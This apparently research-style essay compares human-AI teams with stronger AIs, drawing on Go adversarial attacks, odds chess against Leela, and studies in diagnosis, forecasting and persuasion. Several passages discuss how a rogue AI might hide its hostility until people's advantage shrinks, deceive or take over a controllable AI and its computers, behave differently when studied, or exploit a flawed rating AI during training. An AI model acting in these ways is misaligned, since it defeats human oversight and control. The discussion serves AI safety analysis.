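If the weaker side can't get a copy of the opponent, it can practise on a similar program and hope that both have the same flaw. The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show that this can be unreliable for a program that learned from one target. People did better, including against FineArt, whose code isn't public. But these engines all seem to have learned Go in much the same way, and an opponent with a very different design would probably have different flaws.

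An opponent that deliberately played differently in practice games would cause a worse problem. The weaker side could play a million of them, find a reliable way to win, and then discover in the real contest that the flaw never existed. KataGo played the same way whether or not anyone was studying it.

#### Only one attempt

Even if only one game counts, the weaker side can prepare for it. With an exact copy of the opponent, it can practice privately, even losing a million times, and then win the game that counts with a probability of 97%. Without a copy, its chances are much lower. The adversary won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero. At that rate, someone allowed 20 attempts would have a 71% chance of winning at least once, compared with 6% for a single attempt.

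Pelrine's experience was similar. Although he knew the general method and had studied the adversary's games, he failed many times against one repaired network before he won. He would have lost if his first failure had been final.

### Flaws in the human and the tool

A stronger AI could also use this method against the human's tool. If the tool is a public program, the AI can get a copy and practise against it as many times as it needs. A team that plays its tool's first choice on every move would then lose in the same way as the tool.

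According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can almost always find the right defence against these attacks, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. A human supervising KataGo might therefore beat an adversary that KataGo can't beat alone, which would be a rare case of a much weaker partner improving a superhuman engine by overriding it. But their standard assumes that someone tells the human when to step in, and the human in a human-AI team would have to notice the moment without help. A stronger AI could also look for engine mistakes that seem reasonable to people.

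The tool may have a similar weakness when it judges another AI's work. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the KataGo results, considers a helper AI that rates a main AI during training. If the helper has exploitable flaws, the main AI can earn a higher rating by exploiting them than by doing the task. A reader replied that this would probably just make training somewhat less efficient. The reply is more convincing if people keep checking the work themselves, because they can then correct the helper's mistaken ratings.

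The human also has flaws. Hamade and colleagues found that in team chess, an AI can gain more by tricking the other side's weak player than by helping its own. No person would play an AI a million times to let it learn their weaknesses, but the AI could practise on a model of their moves. Such models are still inaccurate, and a person can change their habits once they notice a trap. People also get tired and make blunders that an opponent doesn't have to plan for, as Kramnik did in Bahrain.

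## How large a head start makes up for less skill?

A weaker side that can't find a flaw in its opponent may still win if it gets a head start. In chess, the stronger player can give a head start, called odds, by removing one or more of their own pieces before the game. According to ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016), Paul Morphy, the best player in the world in the 1850s, beat many amateurs after giving them a knight, a rook or even his queen.

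A head start in chess can be measured in rating points. If a player rated 1800 scores half the points against one rated 2400 who starts without a knight, the knight is worth 600 rating points between those two players.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much extra material an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish 14 at full strength. The blogger's online ratings convert to about 1100 on FIDE's scale, the level of a casual player. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, so under the Elo formula titotal would be expected to score about one point in 1.3 million games with equal material.

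| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's wins | 95% confidence interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 | 56% to nearly 100% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 | 7% to 93% |
| Rook | About 50 | 1 | Near 0% to 11% |
| Knight | A few | 0 | Too few games |

This was one player's informal test, and four games with two extra bishops are too few to tell us much about the win rate. The player also seems to have stopped the rook games at the first win, so 2% is a rough figure. But the queen result doesn't look like a fluke, because another amateur, rated about 1300, reports in *Just how good are modern chess computers* also beating Stockfish when it started without its queen.

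titotal's method was to avoid leaving pieces unprotected and to trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), each side normally starts with 39 points. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30, so titotal began with 30% more. After both sides have traded all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, which is 50% more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

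By the same count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, yet titotal found it far harder to win with. The extra rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and usually lost most of the advantage before the rook came into play. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a post from the Leela Chess Zero project, argues that the usual values apply only to endgames. It estimates that at the start of the game a knight is worth about 3 pawns, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. On those figures, two bishops are worth nearly as much as a queen, and a rook is worth only slightly more than a knight, which fits titotal's results well.

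### Why does the price depend on the players?

Giving each piece a fixed value in rating points is an unreliable way to measure a head start. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* values pieces this way for AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, at about 200 points per pawn. Losing its queen would cut AlphaZero's effective rating from 3500 to about 1500, so a grandmaster should win easily. But at the same value per pawn, Stockfish without a queen would still have been about 450 points stronger than titotal, who should have scored about 7%.

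Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and one of the developers of the engine Komodo, has observed that a handicap is worth more between strong players than between weak ones. titotal quotes his estimates for a knight:

| Weaker player | Rating gap that a knight makes up |
|---|---|
| International master | About 1,000 |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 |

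Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so an extra knight may not last long, while a master rarely gives one up for nothing. As a child, titotal regularly lost to titotal's father, a much stronger player, who played without his queen. titotal had the same advantage in later games against Stockfish, but as a child did not yet know how to use it.

Strong players can draw with much smaller head starts. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura played two games against Stockfish with an extra pawn. In January 2016 he played four games against Komodo, which was rated 3368 to his 2787, with a different head start in each. He drew the two games in which Komodo started without a pawn and the one in which it started without a rook and he started without a knight. He lost the fourth, in which he had equal material and several free opening moves.

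Based on ratings alone, Nakamura would be expected to score 0.14 points in four even games. With head starts, he scored 1.5. Four games are too few to measure precisely how much skill the head starts made up for, especially as the two players' ratings come from different pools. Kaufman's notes, which ChessBase reprinted, describe Nakamura outplaying Komodo early in the third game and then overlooking a way for Komodo to win back material. No grandmaster had beaten Komodo with that handicap in 11 tries.

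Grandmasters with an extra knight were still comfortably ahead. In three matches at these odds, Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish is badly suited to giving odds because it chooses each move as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is far behind, a sound move usually leads to a slow loss, but it rates a trap even lower because the best reply defeats it. Kaufman criticised Komodo for this in its first game against Nakamura, where it traded off a knight and made the draw too easy. He wrote that computers assume the opponent will see what they see, which is a poor assumption in a handicap game.

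*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the alternative with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks randomly, with equal odds for each option, can't be exploited, but only breaks even against a person who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would beat that person every round, but anyone who noticed could switch to scissors and win. An engine without its queen is already losing against perfect play, so it has little to lose by taking that kind of risk.

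Leela's developers built this approach in stages. In 2023 they added a setting called contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes it as also useful for games at odds. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes the setting as telling Leela that its opponent is, say, 400 points weaker, so that it looks for sharper play. In 2024 the developers trained a network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human players.

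The third change, in 2025, was to the search. Until then, more search improved odds play only up to a point. Beyond that point, Leela found the refutations of its own traps and went back to playing like an ordinary engine. Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) describes the new method, which examines the opponent's replies normally for only a limited number of visits to each position. After that, it keeps sampling the replies in the same proportions as before, however bad they turn out to be. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while Leela searches its own moves more deeply.

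Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with the new search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the new search was worth about 150 rating points.

### How did people do against the odds programs?

Two knight-odds matches in 2024 show the effect of the special network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara beat Leela without the network in March, and that Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost to Leela with the network in December. The human score fell from 0.70 per game to 0.32, equivalent to a difference of about 280 Elo points, although Leela was missing the same piece in both matches. The matches were short, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but later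 results also suggest that the network helps.

In May 2025, Nakamura won the first of his 16 games against the knight-odds program and none of the rest (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Others in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games. Kaufman suggested that an extra rook would be the right handicap for Nakamura at that speed. Nakamura tried it about two months later and lost again (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

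The table gives these results and some others. A time of 3+2 means three minutes per player plus two seconds per move.

| Leela's handicap | Human players | Time | Games | Human score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, no special network | Navara, March 2024 | Fast games, mostly 3+2 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 18 | 0.17 |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | Fast games, mostly 3+2 | 14 | 0.32 |
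| Knight | Nakamura, May 2025 | 3+2 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Rook | Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3+2 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3+2 | 59 | 0.25 |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | 90+30 | 31 | 0.29 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3+1 | 34 | 0.59 |

Xiong won a $300 prize offered to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 games with a queen against a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that titled players at or near master strength played more than 400 games at the speed he played, and nobody else managed an even score. Leela tended to keep the position closed, so players couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

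Blitz exaggerates the programs' strength, because Leela needs very little time to play well and people need a lot. In Jerusalem in November 2025, the human players had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela still won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games and lost 5. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates, by comparing those games with the blitz results, that slow play is worth about 600 rating points to the human. By its estimate, a human playing at that pace would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, at knight odds. The knight-odds figure is less certain because the event included only two such games.

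#### What would have happened to titotal?

At queen odds in 3+2 games on Lichess, the break-even rating was 2767 in March and April 2025 when Leela moved first (Kaufman, 2025, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*). titotal's blitz rating there was 1200. The Leela Chess Zero project puts the break-even point in blitz near international master level, or about 2400 on FIDE's scale. If slow play lowered that by 600 points here too, titotal would need a rating of about 1800 to break even and would be 700 points short. The expected score would be about 2%, compared with the 90% win rate against Stockfish. This extrapolates a long way from masters to a casual player, but the conversion alone can't explain so large a difference.

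So titotal's experiment understated what the stronger side can do, because the engine wasn't trying to cause mistakes when an extra queen was enough for an amateur. The odds programs may not have reached the limit of what the stronger side can do either. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of a version of Leela that offers many handicaps, notes that Leela trained against a model of human players in general and could in principle study one person's past games.

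A large enough head start still makes up for less skill. A commenter on the same analysis, who had played only about 15 normal games of chess, needed about ten attempts to beat Leela when it started without both bishops and both knights. The comparison also makes Leela look somewhat stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who are losing often keep going.

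A player who is happy to draw can also do better than some of these scores suggest. Xiong's challenge rewarded a lead, but participants said it was fairly easy to draw because Leela let them repeat moves while it was still far behind. This approach has limits at smaller odds. Pablo Restrepo, a forum member with a Lichess rating of about 2080, drew five of 14 rook-odds games and lost the other nine. In some of the draws, he closed the position and moved his king back and forth.

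### Combining material with an AI adviser

An adviser could supply much of the skill a person needs to use a head start. Nobody won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem with accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela usually reduced its deficit gradually until one serious human error made the game close. An adviser that prevented those errors would be valuable even if it were much weaker than Leela.

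With extra material, a human using a weaker tool no longer has to improve on the tool's moves. They can follow its first choice every time and only need the advantage to last. In an earlier example, an opponent whose moves were better by 0.02 pawns on average gained 1.2 pawns over 60 moves. Against that opponent, a team that started a knight ahead would still be about 1.8 pawns ahead at the end.

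Kaufman's estimates suggest that starting a knight ahead makes up for about 1,000 rating points at the level of an international master, so a team following an engine rated 2600 could be roughly level with an opponent rated 3600. An amateur with the same head start but no engine would lose nearly every game. These estimates predate the odds programs, however, and a stronger opponent could now make better use of its remaining pieces.

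Whether the adviser makes human mistakes also matters. Kaufman reports that giving odds to a program trained on human games is about as easy as giving them to a person of the same strength. He expects the odds programs to have a smaller edge over traditional engines, but still a clear one, because avoiding even trades helps the side with less material against any opponent. This suggests that a traditional engine would be a better adviser here than an equally strong program that imitates humans.

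None of the matches in the table tested a human-AI team. The organisers in Jerusalem took steps to prevent engine help, and anyone suspected of using an engine in Xiong's challenge was ineligible for the prize. A direct test would give an amateur an engine of known strength and a fixed handicap, then raise the opponent's strength until the score was even.

### Could people with a weaker AI beat a rogue one?

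titotal drew a broader conclusion from the games. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where the amateur simply can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they could have the world's armies on their side while the AI still depended on them for electricity and computers. titotal added that a less intelligent but more controllable AI, working with people, might then defeat a much more intelligent one.

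The odds programs weaken the evidence for this conclusion more than the conclusion itself. They show that an amateur with an extra queen should expect to lose to an opponent built for the task. But titotal's proposal gives the extra resources to people with a capable AI, and in chess such a team could be far stronger than any amateur. By the Leela Chess Zero project's estimate, a grandmaster with an extra knight can already score about even against Leela in slow games, and many engines are much stronger than grandmasters.

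The games don't show how large an advantage people would need. titotal thinks 30% more people would be far from enough, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. titotal also accepts that other differences between chess and this kind of conflict favour the more intelligent side.

#### The AI may not reveal itself early

The rules of an odds game fix when play begins and what each side has. A reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. It could behave well until people's advantage was small enough to overcome, and detecting the deception would also be a contest of intelligence.

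This objection doesn't refute titotal's claim, which is about a rogue AI that people do catch early, but it suggests that people are less likely to catch one early. People's resources also help with detection, because people run the computers and can inspect what happens on them. Waiting is also risky for the AI, which could make a mistake or be replaced by a newer system. These are reasons to expect that people would catch some rogue AIs, but probably the less capable ones first, and people would most need their head start against the AI most able to hide.

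#### Resources can change hands

In chess, a captured queen leaves the board, but money, computers and people's loyalty can move to the other side, so an advantage in them can disappear faster. If one side has 39 units of a resource and the other has 30, the side with 30 would have to destroy nine units to draw level, but take over only four and a half.

The same reader pointed out that some strategy video games give the computer a large resource bonus at harder settings, yet skilled players still beat it reliably. This is another form of Kaufman's observation that the richer side has to be good enough to use what it has. A controllable AI is supposed to provide that ability, but it is also one of the resources people could lose to the rogue AI. If the rogue AI deceived the controllable one or took control of the computers it runs on, people would lose their adviser and might have to fight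 it as well.

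## What do human-AI teams achieve outside board games?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone but 0.23 below the better of the two members. They outscored the person by 0.46 when the person was the better member, but scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better.

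Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure on two tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

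The kind of task mattered too. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Choosing a chess move is a decision task, so chess may be a harder test of teamwork than more open-ended work.

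### Does newer AI change the result?

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and all of it predates the past three years of progress. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI, the shortfall against the better member was larger, at 0.35 standard deviations. The studies covered different tasks and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the difference doesn't show that teams have got worse. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

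The newer estimate rests on the few experiments that tested the AI alone. It also depends on AI agents, which searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

Teams did better, even compared with their better member, when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. This result is promising but tentative, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

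### Medical diagnosis

Language models now often score higher than doctors on written cases, so diagnosis is a good test of what a weaker human partner can add. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

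The doctors who received suggestions first answered each case by themselves. In 178 cases, they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, but they corrected their answer in only 85 of them. Bad advice turned just one of their 69 correct answers into a wrong one. Rejecting good advice therefore left them with far more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did.

These counts also suggest that the two partners had different strengths. If the doctors had accepted every correct suggestion and kept every correct answer of their own, they would have been right in roughly 90% of cases, well above GPT-5's score. This calculation assumes that someone always knows which partner is right, as the oracle does in the simulated chess teams.

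Doctors don't always resist bad advice so well. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. An AI assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6% and made consultations about 11% longer. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't. That difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

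The benefit also varies between trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which access to a language model raised the median score only from 74% to 76%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for doctors and AI to work together. Doctors scored 85% and 82% with these methods and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%.

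Teams don't lose to the AI in every medical study. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of this kind and concluded only that doctors with AI did not universally do better than AI alone. Written cases may also make the AI look better than it would with real patients, because someone has already selected the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models did better than people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the doctors were experienced. The doctor may therefore still be the stronger member of the team in a real clinic.

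### Forecasting

Forecasting avoids one problem with written tests, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a question about the future. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked people to predict events listed on the betting market Polymarket between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, and each person entered their own forecast.

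The measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Ming multiplied it by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25, and lower is better. People without AI scored 14.7, and the four models alone averaged 5.5. The people with AI fell into three groups:

| How people used the AI | Forecasters | Error score |
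|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

The last group did better than any of the models but slightly worse than the market, averaging 3.8 against the market's 3.5 (lower is better). Ming nevertheless describes the group as matching the market or even beating it. The group's lead over the average model could be chance.

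Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, so we can't tell whether the method made them accurate or good forecasters tend to work that way. The groups were small, and team members discussed the questions together, so nine forecasters may provide only a few independent results. Someone choosing a partner in advance would get the average of all three groups, about 13.6, which is barely better than people working without AI.

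The forecasting and diagnosis results can be compared by how much of the gap between people and their AI the help closed:

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues, better method) | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Diagnosis (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
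| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | About 90% | 13% |
| Forecasting error, lower is better (Ming) | 14.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 12% |

In each row, an opponent as good as the team's own AI would have outscored the team, and a better opponent would have outscored it by more.

#### Can a team average its forecasts?

A human-AI team can average its two forecasts, so the weaker partner can contribute without overriding the stronger one. Chess teams can't do this because two moves can't be averaged.

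Suppose two forecasters estimate the same number, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the weaker one's errors are typically k times as large. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives the weaker forecaster a weight of 1/(1 + k²). When k is 2, that weight is 20%, and the average has a typical error 11% smaller than the stronger forecaster's. When k is 5, the weight falls to about 4% and the improvement to 2%. An equal-weight average has a typical error 12% larger than the stronger forecaster's even when k is 2.

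The benefit shrinks further if the two forecasters' errors are correlated. Once the correlation reaches 1/k, the weaker forecaster should get no weight. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about groups of models, where a weaker forecaster that makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the rest.

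Human forecasts may not differ enough from the AI's, or may be too inaccurate, for averaging to help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this on predictions about new ventures. No combination of a person's predictions with a model's did better than the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did alone. However, the study combined the predictions after they were made, so people and models could not influence each other's reasoning.

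The best human forecasters may be close enough to AI in skill to improve a human-AI team's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records, and finds the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead. Professional forecasters still did better than the bots in a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran from January to April 2026.

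### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had no AI help during conversations. They disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. The study therefore measures how far unaided people are behind AI, but not how much of that gap a human-AI team could close.

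AI was much more persuasive than elite debaters working without its help. In text conversations about British policy issues, AI shifted people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by about 8 points.

The researchers did test AI help before the contest. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. When they tried again, the gap was 4.1 points instead of 6.0. Their own persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. Kellin Pelrine also prepared with an AI before playing KataGo, but he learned to exploit a specific flaw, and the debaters found nothing comparable.

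Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A debater with a live AI assistant could write as much as the opposing AI by sending the assistant's drafts. But reading a 294-word draft takes about a minute, and checking its facts takes much longer, so the debater would have to choose between supervising the assistant and keeping up with the opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so taking the time to remove false claims might not make the debater more persuasive.

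### Long tasks

People seem to add more when the AI has to stay on track through a long task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

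OpenAI grouped the agents' tasks by how long they would take a person. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. An AI classifier judged the time needed and the outcome, and the company was reporting on its own product. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, since the researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted.

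Still, there are good reasons to expect human help to matter here, because small risks accumulate over a long task. If an agent has a 10% chance of going badly wrong in each hour, it completes an eight-hour task about 43% of the time. A supervisor who catches and fixes half of those mistakes raises that to 66%. An agent solving the wrong problem is often easier to notice than a chess engine choosing a slightly inferior move. The supervisor also knows things the agent doesn't, such as what the result is for.

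This advantage may not last. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Supervision also doesn't help against an opponent that has an equally good supervisor or no longer needs one.

### The case for centaurs

Saghafian and Idan (2024) argue in *Effective Generative AI* that developers in many fields should concentrate on centaurs instead of pure AI. Their best evidence comes from work with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on reducing transplant patients' risk of readmission. A system that combined an algorithm with experts' intuition did better than the algorithm alone, even though the algorithm alone did far better than the best expert.

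Saghafian and Idan use "centaur" to mean a model trained on human judgements as well as other data. The training limits how much those judgements can affect the result. Unlike the human in a chess centaur, the person supplies information but doesn't make the final decision. This is much like giving the weaker forecaster a small weight, and it keeps people from overriding the machine too often.

Saghafian and Idan cite research suggesting that intuition is reliable only when people have long experience in a stable environment with good feedback. Hospitals that treat many similar patients can provide these conditions. People facing a new AI much stronger than themselves would have little relevant experience, and the AI could make what they had learned useless by changing its behaviour.

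Others defend teams in which people have a larger role. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining the best human forecasters with AI, although the company has a financial interest in this conclusion because it sells human forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers have mostly studied poor ways of combining people and AI, in which both do the whole task and the person picks an answer. They therefore don't conclude from the average losses that people and AI should work apart. Dividing the work might produce better results, but only three of the 106 experiments in their 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance.

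### The missing experiment

None of these studies set a human-AI team against an AI opponent. They measure performance on a task, where a mistake loses a few points and no opponent tries to cause more mistakes. Even in the persuasion experiments, the people and the AI never argued with each other, because each talked to a different member of the public.

The studies also rarely show how a team with a weaker AI compares with a stronger AI working alone. Ming's pilot could have tested this, because it gave teams one of four models, and the least accurate had an error score of 7.1 against 4.6 for the best two. But Ming reports only combined results for teams using all four. The 2014 chess matches remain the clearest test, though they lasted only six games.

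A better experiment could use a betting contest on future events. Two sides would see the same question, exchange bets with each other until a deadline, and win the round if they made money when the answer became known. The opponent could then respond to the team's mistakes and try to mislead it. The same strong AI would play against five kinds of side:

| Side facing the strong AI | What its score would measure |
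|---|---|
| A weaker AI alone | How far behind the tool is |
| A person alone | How far behind the person is |
| The person with the weaker AI | Whether the person adds to the tool, and whether the team draws level |
| The person with a copy of the strong AI | Whether the person does harm when the tools are equal |
| The weaker AI, using the person's forecasts with a weight learned from past rounds | Whether the person should make the final decision |

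If each round ends in a win or a loss, the researchers would need about 350 rounds with a person and 350 without to show reliably that the person raises the tool's score from 0.30 to 0.40. To show an increase from 0.40 to 0.45, they would need about 1,500 of each. These figures assume that the rounds are independent, so the study would also need many different people.

Researchers should repeat the contest with teams using several different weaker AIs, under both short and long deadlines. If a person adds about the same amount however far the team's AI is behind the opponent, the team could draw level only when that gap is small. If the person adds less as the gap grows, as the simulated chess teams suggest, even a large improvement against an equal opponent would be little evidence of how much a person helps against a much stronger one.

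## Would the same hold in a conflict between people and an AI?

Nobody has tested people with AI tools in a planned contest against a hostile AI. Writers who discuss such a contest argue mainly from how tools, companies and societies work. The case for expecting it to be fairly even comes mainly from two essays from 2022.

### The case for near-parity

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that "human level" keeps rising because people keep getting better tools. Her example is an AI agent that makes art. It would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tools with the same abilities as the agents, the agents may never be far ahead of them at important tasks.

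Grace argues that the gap between people and the agents would be smaller, but says she isn't claiming people would be better. AI systems would then gain power more slowly, and people could respond more easily, for example by subsidising human involvement in the economy. She still considers an existential catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern.

A smaller gap could give people much more time. Suppose AI agents control 1% of the world's resources, and the ratio of their resources to people's grows by 50% a year. They would control half in about 11 years. If better tools for people cut that growth to 10% a year, reaching half would take about 48 years. The agents would still overtake people eventually, unless people used the extra time to change something.

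In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman object to the comparison with chess because people in a real conflict will use every tool they have, including AI. They distinguish short-term AI from long-term AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. Long-term AI plans its own strategy over years, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until it has played out.

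In their view, a long-term AI would have to overpower people who have short-term AI, not just people as they are today. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little advantage, if any, because most of the benefit of AI would come from engineering, which AI would do at both firms.

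### Agents can use tools too

Critics reply that an AI agent can use the same tools. If a program that finds software flaws helps people, the agent can run it too, so giving both sides better tools may leave the agent ahead.

But giving both sides the same tool can also shrink the gap between them, as it seems to have done for Kasparov and Topalov at León. This can happen when the tool is much better than both users at whatever decides the contest, which no tool can be if the agent is itself the most capable system available. Even with the same tools, the two sides could then still differ in what mattered most, because one would have a person where the other had the agent.

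Critics also point out that in chess, the human eventually hindered the engine. This is good evidence that people add little to a superhuman AI, but it doesn't show that they must lose to one, since a person with an equally strong engine can follow its advice. Which side has the better AI affects the outcome much more than what the person adds.

Another reply is that developers have no obvious reason to stop at what Grace calls superhuman AI, which is somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Competition gives them reasons to continue, because once defenders use AI to repair software, attackers need a better AI to find the remaining flaws. People's own abilities stay roughly the same, so they can keep up only if their tools improve as fast as the agents do.

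### When would a person with a tool fall behind?

Grace suggests that one advantage an agent might have over a person with a tool is that no equivalent tool exists, for example because training a system to have the ability always produces an agent. Since she wrote, people have started using agents for much of their work. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People may therefore have access to the ability they need, but only as an agent that they would have to trust.

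An agent also has access to its final goal at every step, while a tool that does one part of a job may not. This seems to have mattered in the simulated chess teams, where the expert manager judged moves without accounting for who would play the rest of the game. A person can reduce this problem by giving the tool more information about the goal, but a tool that tracks a goal through a long series of steps is already close to being an agent.

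The last advantage is convenience, because people use an ability of their own more smoothly than a separate tool. Grace compares someone who is quick at mental arithmetic with someone who has to take out a calculator. The first person might buy cheaper groceries, but probably wouldn't make large financial decisions much better, because those are worth the trouble of using a calculator.

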